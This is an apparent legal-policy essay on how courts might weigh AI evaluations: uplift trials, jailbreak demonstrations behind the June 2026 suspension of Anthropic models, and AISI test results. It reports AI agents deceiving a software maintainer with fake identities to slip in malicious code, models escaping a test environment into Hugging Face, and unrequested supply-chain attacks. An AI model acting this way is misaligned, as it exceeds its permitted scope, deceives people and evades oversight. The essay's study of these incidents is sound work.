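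But the developer's preferred figure has a bigger weakness, which is the trial's low statistical power. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site concedes that one or two lucky participants could change the result substantially.

The result still provides some evidence. Nine people finished, four of them in the AI group. The chance of exactly that split is about 25% if AI made no difference and about 10.5% if AI doubled the odds of finishing. A judge who thought these two possibilities equally likely before the trial should afterwards put the probability of a doubling at about 30%.

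Under Rule 702, the developer's expert could safely testify that the trial found no significant difference in how often the groups completed the core tasks. She should not testify that AI doesn't help novices build viruses, because the trial was too small to show that. Researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success at these low success rates.

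The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to a post for METR (2026) by Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors. Righetti considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money. He proposes running such trials about twice a year, partly because developers have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

The trial compares well with most capability evaluations on the *Daubert* factors. Its protocol, analysis plan and code are public. The researchers changed their statistical test and lowered the yield required for virus production, but made both changes before they learned who was in which group. A government lawyer might ask about the trial's funding, because one of its three funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body funded by AI developers. Hong and colleagues say the funders were consulted on the design but had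 no authority over it.

### Written tests and smaller trials

AI helps novices much more on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered about 5% of questions correctly without AI and just over 17% with it. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two percentages is about 3.4, so testimony that AI made novices four times more accurate would slightly overstate the result. On a set of long virology tasks, however, novices scored slightly lower with AI.

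Recent models working alone scored 55% to 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions, while novices with AI scored 28% and experts averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices evidently failed to get or recognize many of the right answers the models could give. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

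AI may have helped so little in the laboratory because laboratory work depends on manual skill, which people pick up by watching and practicing. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model. The models' mistakes may also explain the result. SecureBio and RAND researchers read the participants' transcripts and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

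The government would much prefer the second explanation, bad advice, because a newer model could give better advice, and the 2025 result would then be weak evidence about that model. If novices fail mainly because they are clumsy, the result should remain more relevant as models improve. The transcripts suggest that bad advice was at least part of the problem, so the developer of a much stronger model should not rely too heavily on a trial of its predecessors.

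Developers run their own uplift trials, mostly on written work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a trial with 33 PhD-level biologists, who scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, although even the best plans were not fully workable. Hands-on trials have been rare and small; one at Los Alamos National Laboratory had ten participants. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a large laboratory trial of any model released this year.

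### Relative risk and the "more than doubled" rule

Courts already have a rule for drawing a legal conclusion from a ratio like 1.42, and it comes from a later ruling in *Daubert*. After the Supreme Court sent the case back, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, ruled against the families again in 1995. California law required them to prove that Bendectin had more likely than not caused their own children's limb defects.

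About one baby in 1,000 has such a defect without exposure to the drug. If the drug raised the rate to 1.5 in 1,000, two out of three affected children would have been affected anyway. In general, an exposure that multiplies a risk by R accounts for (R − 1)/R of the cases among exposed people, so the drug is the more likely cause of a given child's injury only if it more than doubles the rate. None of the families' experts claimed an increase that large, and the court held their testimony inadmissible.

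A manual for federal judges had stated the same threshold in 1994, and defense lawyers in toxic-injury cases quickly adopted it, according to Schachtman Law. The threshold can also help plaintiffs. Schachtman Law reports that in a later California case about the diabetes drug Actos, the court held that studies with ratios of 2.54 to 6.97 were admissible as evidence that the drug had probably caused a particular person's bladder cancer.

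If a court applied the rule to AI, the written tests would satisfy it but the laboratory trial would not. The laboratory trial's ratio of 1.42 means that AI accounts for about 30% of the successes among people who use it, while the written tests' ratio of 3.4 gives about 71%. The statistical model that produced the 1.42 also directly estimated a ratio of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks. That estimate undercuts a possible government argument that 1.42 should be cubed, giving about 2.9, because an attacker must complete three tasks.

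Even in injury cases, some legal scholars object that judges have turned the rule into a fixed requirement for how strong the science must be. The Ninth Circuit admitted that some people whom a drug had injured would lose under it, and allowed that a ratio below 2 could suffice with other evidence about the plaintiff. The formula also misses cases that an exposure only makes happen sooner. Someone who grew the cells six days sooner with AI, but would eventually have grown them without it, does not count as an extra success.

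The "more than doubled" rule assigns responsibility for an injury that has already happened. An official making an emergency finding has to judge how likely a future catastrophe is and how much a model adds to that likelihood, so she needs the absolute risk. Suppose the chance of a successful attack in a given year is 1 in 1,000 without AI, and one model multiplies it by 1.42. That adds about 1 chance in 2,400, which is alarming if the attack could kill a million people. Now suppose the chance is 1 in 10 million, and another model multiplies it by ten. That adds less than 1 chance in a million. Only the second model would meet the "more than doubled" rule, even though the first adds far more risk.

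Nobody knows the real starting figure. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that successful biological attacks are exceedingly rare and that the people who want to commit one seldom have the expertise. AI might also change how many people try, which a trial can't measure because every participant has already agreed to attempt the task. The rule would fit better after an attack, if the government had to prove that a model had caused the deaths.

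### *Matrixx* and results that are not significant

The government would also need to answer the developer's point that almost nothing in the trial was statistically significant, and would probably cite *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). Investors accused Matrixx of hiding reports that some users of Zicam, its leading product, had lost their sense of smell. The company argued that the reports did not matter to investors without a statistically significant link. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that as a fixed rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Court looked instead at the "total mix" of information available to investors, including the source and content of the reports.

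*Matrixx* gives the government limited support. According to SCOTUSblog's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*, the Court held that the investors had stated a claim, so their suit could proceed. They had not proved that Zicam harmed anyone. An investor may reasonably want to know about an unproven risk, but a developer would argue that switching off its model requires stronger evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Trapped in the Matrixx* criticizes the Court for not clearly distinguishing statistical significance from proof of causation.

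Under the FRONTIER Act's "adequate evidence" standard, an official could use the cell-culture result to support a reasonable belief that AI helps novices grow cells, but she would need other evidence to believe that it helps them make a weapon.

### Harmless tasks and ordinary volunteers

No ethics board would let researchers ask volunteers to build a dangerous virus, so the trial used harmless materials and tasks that did not form a single process. The Bendectin researchers could study the harm at issue because about 17.5 million American women had already taken the drug, but no comparable population has tried to build a biological weapon with AI.

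The substitutes bias the result in both directions. The volunteers had a ready-made laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build, and some tasks were simpler than the real ones. But they worked alone for eight weeks, were not allowed to study at home, and had no cause that might drive them to keep going for years. Righetti says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

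Novices may also be the wrong people to study. A trained biologist can ask better questions and spot more of a model's mistakes, so AI might help her get further even if it raises her chances of success by a smaller factor. Righetti expects trials with expert teams to be substantially harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

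A court that heard from one of the trial's researchers would therefore probably also need a virologist to explain how much harder the real work is than the harmless version. Some of that explanation might be too dangerous to give in open court.

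## Red-team demonstrations and the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models

Red-teamers need to find only one way past a model's protections. They change their approach whenever it fails and report what worked, which produces a demonstration but no success rate. In Active Site's randomized trial, by contrast, the researchers fixed the tasks and main outcome in advance and had to accept whatever result they got. By most accounts, a red-team demonstration prompted the US government order that took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide in June 2026.

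### What a demonstration can prove

Many red teams look for jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. A successful jailbreak is fairly easy to prove, because another person with access to the same version can try the same inputs and check the output. An expert would not need statistics to tell a judge that the safeguards had failed.

She would have much more trouble saying how likely an attacker is to find the same technique. Red teams don't always count their failed attempts, and the count wouldn't mean much if they did. The usual calculation for a run of failures assumes the same chance of success on each attempt, but red-teamers' chances change as they learn what doesn't work.

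The effort a jailbreak took is the nearest substitute for a rate. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, wrote on June 9 that his team needed a few hours to get malicious answers to single questions from Claude Fable 5. After two more days, the model would sometimes carry out several malicious steps in a row, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Davies called this "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior.

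Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that AISI, the US government, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch, and that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. Both this statement and the earlier one about a few hours can be true. Since the government's lawyer would quote the lower figure and the developer's lawyer the higher one, the judge would need to know how skilled the testers were and whether they had access or information that an attacker would lack.

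Testers who have a technique can run it many times to measure how often it works. Anthropic later trained a new classifier to stop the bypass behind the June order, and says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Someone with a 1% chance on each try would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 tries (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Anthropic says that whatever gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might catch a user who kept trying. But the 99% figure applies only to that technique, and a new one could succeed more often.

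Fixing the safeguards also makes the original demonstration harder to check, because outsiders can no longer repeat the jailbreak on the public service. A judge who expected a dispute over the demonstration would have to tell the developer early to keep the old version.

### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

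Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to SiliconANGLE, The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science and technology advisers, said that the White House asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to patch Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei declined.

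On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and members of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The government did not publish the letter, so lawyers at first had to guess its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) inferred that it was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts most decisions made under it from the APA's provisions on judicial review. The letter confirmed this when Bloomberg obtained and published it on June 16. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited the Act's provision on interim controls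 for emerging technology and a regulation on exports that could serve military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China.

The Harvard Law Review essay questions whether either provision covers the order. Commerce has traditionally treated a technology as released when someone receives the technology itself, such as source code, but Fable 5 users receive only its answers. The company Legion Legaltech made this argument in a lawsuit on June 23.

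By then Anthropic's engineers were meeting officials almost daily. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The controls lasted 18 days. The hearing process in the FRONTIER Act could take up to 40 days, so a similar order could end before anyone ruled on the evidence.

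### The evidence on each side

Anthropic said on the day of the order that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the company had received only "verbal evidence" of one possible jailbreak, which it described as narrow. Anthropic had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. In that report, Fable 5 found some software vulnerabilities, which Anthropic called minor and already known, and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

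Amazon has not publicly described its findings. A company spokesman said only that governments often ask Amazon for advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5 e Fable 5*. The Italian site also notes that Amazon is a major shareholder in Anthropic, which makes its warning more credible because it had a financial reason to keep quiet.

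The government says it acted on more than a warning. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a committee member pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said the State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

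Anthropic's main defense was that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities when it gave them the same work. All eight models it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

If the comparison with weaker models is sound, the demonstration loses most of its value as evidence. Nobody disputed that the underlying model was dangerous in the wrong hands, since Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The dispute was over whether the bypass gave the public access to that ability or only to routine work that the safeguards blocked out of caution. If weak models can produce the same demonstration, a judge would expect to see it in either case, so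 it would barely help the judge decide which is true.

The government would have two good replies. First, Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and flaws are easier to find once someone knows where they are. A judge would ask whether the other models received the same code with no extra hints. Second, a demonstration establishes only a lower bound on what a technique can do. Amazon's researchers may have stopped once they had something worth reporting, while an attacker would have kept going.

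### What a judge would have needed

A second team could have settled most of this within days by using the bypass on Fable 5 and testing it on hacking tasks that Mythos 5 can complete and weaker models can't. If Fable 5 had completed them, Anthropic's comparison would no longer have mattered. If it had kept failing, the government would have had evidence of a gap in the safeguards, but not of a dangerous one. The team would have needed to record the version, the number of attempts and the grading method before it began.

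Some of this testing may have happened. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That testimony would help a developer, because the old safeguards were in place when Commerce issued its order. But the only public account of CAISI's opinion comes from Anthropic, which benefits from it, and a judge would insist on CAISI's own report and probably a witness from its staff. The judge would also ask when CAISI ran the tests, since any run after June 12 can't have been the evaluation Kessler described.

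The new classifier is ambiguous evidence. A government lawyer might argue that Anthropic built it because the old safeguards were defective. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars parties from using a later repair to prove that a product was defective, so that companies aren't afraid to fix things. But the rule covers only repairs that would have made an earlier injury less likely. There was no injury in June, so a judge might allow the argument.

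Even with good test results, the parties would have lacked an accepted way of saying how serious the bypass was. The chief executive of Luta Security, a security firm, said that what Amazon had found wasn't a jailbreak at all, according to Punto Informatico. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on measuring a jailbreak's severity and that governments have no agreed standard for when to act. It has proposed four criteria, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The public accounts of the June bypass would give a court only a rough idea of how it scores on them:

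| Criterion | Question | Public evidence on the June bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take a user beyond existing tools? | Not far, if Anthropic's comparison is sound |
| Breadth | For how many kinds of attack does it work? | Disputed: Anthropic calls it narrow, but Amazon reportedly found flaws in at least four programs |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort would it take to turn it into an attack? | Unclear: the model demonstrated one exploit, and nobody has reported an attack |
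| Discoverability | How easily could someone obtain it? | Unclear: Amazon's researchers had found it by the third day after release |

A developer could not yet rely heavily on this scale in court. Anthropic proposed it while its own jailbreak was in dispute, and judges prefer methods that experts developed independently of the case. If other companies and governments adopt the scale, a future court could treat it as a standard that predates the case.

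Commerce's choice of law made its position harder to defend, because the regulation it cited concerns use by foreign military intelligence, and a demonstration that Fable 5 could find minor flaws doesn't establish who would use it or for what. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Commerce didn't explain in its letter which military-intelligence uses it had in mind. Punto Informatico cites a Semafor report that officials were also worried about a Chinese group getting access to the models. Evidence of such access would have been much more relevant to the regulation than any red-team result, but it would have come from investigators rather than AI testers.

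On June 18, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Commerce for most of the information a judge would have wanted. They included Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Their questions covered the red-team reports behind the decision, the people who prepared them, whether other public models had the same capability, and whether Commerce had tested all models against the same standard. They also asked what would persuade Commerce to lift the controls.

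Commerce again published no test results when it lifted the controls. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter withdrawing them instead listed Anthropic's promises to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards and releases, and report malicious activity.

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) argues that a fast and sweeping suspension was the conservative choice if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities. This case for acting before examining the evidence is persuasive for the first few days, when the government may have only a phone call and a short report. It becomes less persuasive with each day that officials could have spent repeating the demonstration, and the order had no end date that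 would have forced them to repeat it.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin struck down another security measure against Anthropic that had little evidence behind it, the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. The case grew out of a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, and she ruled that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she wrote of the government's file, "The record is slim." Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as writing that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". The June order at least began with a technical finding, so a judge might view it more favorably, but only if Commerce could produce the evaluation.

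### Unsanctioned conduct in AISI's tests

An official might also want to halt a model because of what it does without being asked. In July 2026, AISI found such evidence by accident while running a hacking challenge on seven models to compare an old simulated network with a new one. In 10 of the 122 runs, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

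AISI counted 19 such actions. Its figures imply the following breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

A government expert could safely testify that Mythos 5 took these actions, but not that it misbehaves in 21% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. Chance alone would produce a split between the two models at least this uneven only about 2% of the time, but that calculation assumes independent runs. The incident is therefore closer to a red-team demonstration than to a measurement.

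The developer's lawyers would then ask what caused the behavior, and they could point to several features of AISI's tests. AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers and allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules. AISI also can't yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real.

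Some of these explanations cover only part of the evidence. AISI found that agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. OpenAI says the instructions specified which networks to attack and named several systems that were off limits, so the agents had at least some notice of what they were allowed to attack.

Commentators disagree about who is to blame. Willison (2026), who blogs about software and AI, wrote that AISI "accidentally attacked other companies". Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* presented the incident as evidence of "a growing problem of control". A court would not have to choose, because poor supervision by the testers and a model willing to deceive strangers can both be causes. AISI plans to have METR review the incident independently, and that review would be more useful to a judge than either description.

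The incident would also be hard to classify under the AI Kill Switch Act, which does not clearly define the limits of structured testing. The developer would have a stronger argument that this was testing than it would after a sandbox escape, because AISI itself had opened the internet connection. The government could answer that the people the agent tried to deceive had never agreed to take part in a test.

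AISI has since measured similar conduct in a full simulation, where no outsider could get hurt. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, again with the classifiers off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (TNW, 2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (Gooding) also reports gaps in monitoring.

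These percentages are better evidence of a difference between two models than the July figures are. If AISI gave both models the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by GPT-5.6 Sol. If those runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than 1% of the time. However, a model that recognizes a simulated internet may behave differently on the real one.

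### Whether tests without safeguards fit the question

*Daubert* requires expert evidence to "fit" the issue before the court. The Supreme Court gave the example of an astronomer's knowledge of the moon's phases, which can help a jury decide whether a certain night was dark, but not whether a person was likely to behave irrationally that night, unless evidence links the moon's phase to such behavior. Similarly, a test of a model without its safeguards can be good evidence of what the model can do, but may not help a judge decide what the public can do with it.

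Courts apply a similar rule to experiments that recreate an accident. In *Fusco v. General Motors* (1993), a driver blamed her crash on a broken part in her car, and the company wanted to show the jury videos of the same part coming apart in a test car on a track. The federal appeals court in Boston upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the videos because the test conditions were not similar enough to those of the crash. Judges are more lenient when an experiment only illustrates a general principle. AISI's results would probably satisfy the rule if offered as an illustration of how capable agents can behave, but less easily if offered as a prediction about a chatbot with its classifiers on.

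The fit depends on which use of the model the official wants to stop. For an order against the public version, she would also need evidence of how often the safeguards fail, which red-teaming can supply. If, for example, classifiers had stopped nine out of ten of Astra's simulated attacks, the 29.2% would have fallen to about 3%, or 1 run in 34. That would still be a lot for a model with millions of users if it applied to ordinary use, but an expert who assumed it did would be guessing, because AISI's agents were working on hard hacking challenges that hardly any of those users will give a model.

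Tests run without safeguards are much more relevant to an order against internal use. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act covers a developer's own use of a model as well as its release, and developers sometimes run models internally with fewer restrictions than the public gets. AISI concluded from the July incident that harm may come from capable agents in internal research or privileged-access settings, as well as from people who misuse public models. The tests are also relevant to the risk of weight theft, because a thief could remove the classifiers at once.

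Mythos 5 falls somewhere between Fable 5 and the configurations AISI tested in July. Anthropic gave it to trusted partners with fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but AISI says the configurations it tested are not commercially available. Commerce therefore could not assume that the July results apply to the version the partners had. It would need to know which protections that version had, and ideally AISI would rerun the challenge in a simulation with exactly those protections on. AISI could then run the same tasks with Fable 5's safeguards, which would give a judge three results for one underlying model with only the protections changed.

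## From a test result to a legal threshold of danger

Even if AISI tested a model with every combination of protections, an official would know only how the model behaves in tests. To justify an emergency order, she also has to show that this behavior creates a risk outside them, and that the risk is the kind the statute describes. American judges have dealt with both steps in cases about chemicals, where scientists also had to reason from laboratory results to human harm.

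### The analytical gap in *Joiner*

Robert Joiner, an electrician for the city of Thomasville, Georgia, often put his hands and arms into the fluid inside electrical transformers. In 1983 the city discovered PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, in some of that fluid. Joiner later developed lung cancer. He had smoked for about eight years, but his experts attributed the cancer at least partly to the PCBs. The trial judge excluded their opinions, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that ruling in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997).

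The experts relied partly on studies of infant mice. Researchers had injected massive doses of PCBs into the mice's stomachs or abdomens, and the mice had developed a different type of cancer from Joiner's. The experts also cited four studies of people. In one, the researchers saw no grounds for connecting the workers' lung cancer deaths to their exposure. Another found an increase in lung cancer deaths that wasn't statistically significant. A third didn't mention PCBs, and the fourth involved people who had also eaten toxic rice oil.

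Joiner's side argued as if the only question was whether animal studies can ever support an expert's opinion, and never explained how these mouse studies applied to him. The Court accepted that experts commonly extrapolate from data, but held that a judge need not admit an opinion "connected to existing data only by the ipse dixit of the expert", meaning the expert's bare word. In *Daubert*, the Court had told judges to consider only an expert's methods, not her conclusions. According to Faegre Drinker's *Eleventh Circuit Affirms Exclusion of Expert Opinion Based on Unjustified Analogy* (2022), *Joiner* softened that distinction, and its approach later became part of Rule 702.

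Suppose a government expert tells a judge that Claude Mythos Preview poses an imminent risk of a billion-dollar attack because it took over The Last Ones, AISI's practice network, in 6 of 10 attempts. She would have to explain why success on this small, undefended network supports a prediction about an attack hundreds of times as costly on actively defended targets. It wouldn't be enough to say that practice networks are a respected way to test models.

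Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented in part, thought the Court had been unfair to Joiner's experts. They hadn't claimed that any one study proved their case. They had weighed all the studies together, as the Environmental Protection Agency does when it assesses cancer risks, whereas the trial judge had examined them one by one. An AI expert could also combine different kinds of evidence. She might add the July 2026 incident in which, according to Anadolu Agency, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The incident would help because Hugging Face is a real company with real defenses, whereas the practice network had no defenders. If the order concerned a different model, she would also have to show that it was at least as capable as those two. Tests on ten more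 practice networks without defenders would add much less, because they would share the same weakness.

The majority held that the trial judge could reject Joiner's studies individually or in combination. But as Stevens pointed out, the Court didn't hold that admitting them would have been wrong. Another judge could therefore admit a well-explained combination of AI evidence, and an agency, which doesn't have to follow Rule 702, could rely on such evidence more freely.

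### What a practice network leaves out

To get from The Last Ones to an imminent billion-dollar attack, the government's expert needs at least six further premises:

| Premise | Why the network test doesn't establish it | Where evidence could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will attack | AISI gave the instruction to attack | Intelligence agencies, police, misuse reports |
| The attacker can use the model and get into the network | AISI already had the model and started it inside the network | Red-team results, customer records, security audits |
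| The attack will beat real defenses | No staff or software defended the network | Tests with defenders or on consenting companies |
| The damage will be large enough | Success meant taking control, not causing losses | Insurers, engineers, past attacks |
| The model will make a difference | AISI didn't measure what attackers could do without it | The same test on models that anyone can get |
| It will happen soon | A test has no bearing on attackers' plans | Evidence of preparations, or of when attackers will get access |

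The premise about damage is easy to overlook. If losing control of its network costs a small company $2 million, an attacker would need to take over 500 such networks to do $1 billion of damage. The FRONTIER Act would require all of that damage to come from a single incident. A program that spread through all 500 companies might count as one incident, but separate attacks by 500 criminals probably wouldn't. The Last Ones doesn't test whether a model could build such a program.

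An expert who filled all six gaps could still fail *Daubert*'s requirement of fit, which is that testimony must bear on the question the court has to decide. The Office of Rep. Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act gives the financial threshold as $1 billion in property damage. Victims of cyberattacks often lose sales, pay ransoms and spend money on repairs. A sound prediction of $1 billion in lost sales might not bear on that threshold unless the judge read "property damage" broadly.

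The network test supports only a small part of the argument, as rough numbers show. Suppose there is a 1 in 2 chance that a capable group attempts a major attack in the next three months, a 1 in 5 chance that such a group gets past the model's safeguards, a 1 in 10 chance that it then beats the target's defenses, and a 1 in 20 chance that a successful attack does $1 billion of damage. The overall chance is 1 in 2,000. The test is evidence about only the third figure, the chance of beating the defenses. If the result had raised that figure from 1 in 30 to 1 in 10, the overall chance would have tripled from 1 in 6,000. Whether 1 in 2,000 is high enough to halt a model depends on the law.

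### What counts as a catastrophic risk in law

The official has to prove, to whatever standard of proof applies, that there is a risk of the kind the statute describes, not that a catastrophe will probably happen. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency in frontier AI, has become the model for that description. It defines catastrophic risk for publication and reporting duties, and does not let the state halt a model. Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act use nearly the same numerical thresholds for orders to halt a model. The AI Kill Switch Act sets much lower thresholds.

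| Law or proposal | Deaths or injuries | Financial harm | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Not applicable, since it contains no power to halt a model |
| Anthropic's draft | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | Imminent risk |
| FRONTIER Act | 50 or more deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion or more | Present or impending risk |
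| AI Kill Switch Act | 10 or more deaths | $100 million or more | Harm that has already happened, or another loss-of-control incident |

The AI Kill Switch Act's figures concern harm that has already happened, so an official applying them would need to prove that the AI system caused the harm rather than predict an attack. That is closer to the dispute in *Joiner*. The Anadolu Agency report describes the financial figure as economic damage, so lost sales would probably count toward it.

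Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and material. In negligence law, a harm is foreseeable if a person could reasonably have anticipated its general kind, even if they couldn't have predicted the exact events. Capability evaluations are strong evidence of foreseeability. If a developer's own tests showed that a model could attack networks, the developer could hardly argue that a cyberattack was unforeseeable.

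"Material" is harder, because neither text gives a minimum probability. The government would probably cite *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), in which the D.C. Circuit upheld limits on lead in gasoline. The court reasoned that danger depends on both probability and severity, so a less likely harm can justify action if it would be more severe. A 1 in 2,000 chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $500,000, probably much less than the cost of shutting down a leading model for three months. The same chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of 500 lives. A judge could reasonably find only the second risk material.

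The model must also "materially" contribute to the harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, help with weapons, including cyber weapons, counts only if it is not otherwise publicly available. A comparison with weaker public models, like the one Anthropic made for Fable 5, could therefore decide the case under this bill.

The government could avoid this requirement by relying on a different part of the definition, which covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The network test fits that part well because no human helped the model. But a criminal who picks a target, starts the model and checks on its progress may be providing meaningful oversight, and if so the attack would fall under the weapons provision instead. The drafters could settle this by saying whether an attacker's supervision counts as meaningful oversight.

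The parties would probably argue most about "imminent". The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the requirement applies to the risk rather than the attack. A government lawyer could argue that the risk exists as soon as attackers can get the model, even if they need two years to prepare. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about contaminated land, the Supreme Court similarly read "imminent and substantial endangerment" to require a threat that exists now, though its effects may come later. The D.C. Circuit said in *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1972) that a pesticide could be an imminent hazard if serious harm was substantially likely during the year or two that ordinary proceedings would take.

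A developer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless, since almost any catastrophic risk worth worrying about exists now. The bill also uses "catastrophic risk" without "imminent" for its reporting duties, which suggests that emergency orders require something more. Provisional orders expire after 45 days and final orders after 90 unless the Secretary renews them with a new finding. A judge might infer from these limits that Congress meant "imminent" as within months, and ask for evidence that attackers could act in that time.

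Justice Stephen Breyer's concurrence in *Joiner* offers an argument for a high threshold. He wanted judges to screen evidence carefully so that liability "points towards the right substances and does not destroy the wrong ones". An emergency order can similarly damage a useful model. The argument against a high threshold is that by the time the government can prove that a catastrophe is imminent, thieves may have copied the model or attackers may have finished preparing. Critics such as Hashim have called Anthropic's draft too weak, and its requirement of imminent catastrophe is one reason an order under it is hard to get.

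Anthropic's answer to its critics is a court order against a model that is both dangerously capable and poorly safeguarded. This would remove the need for most of the premises in the table above, because the government would no longer have to predict who will attack, when, or how much damage they will do, and testers can measure both capability and safeguards. But Congress would have to define "dangerously capable", and the obvious source is the thresholds that developers have already written for themselves.

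### Thresholds written by developers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it.

In biology, a High model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. A Critical model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make one itself with the right equipment and no human help. Anthropic has two similar thresholds. CB-1 covers help with known chemical and biological weapons for people with basic training, and CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage.

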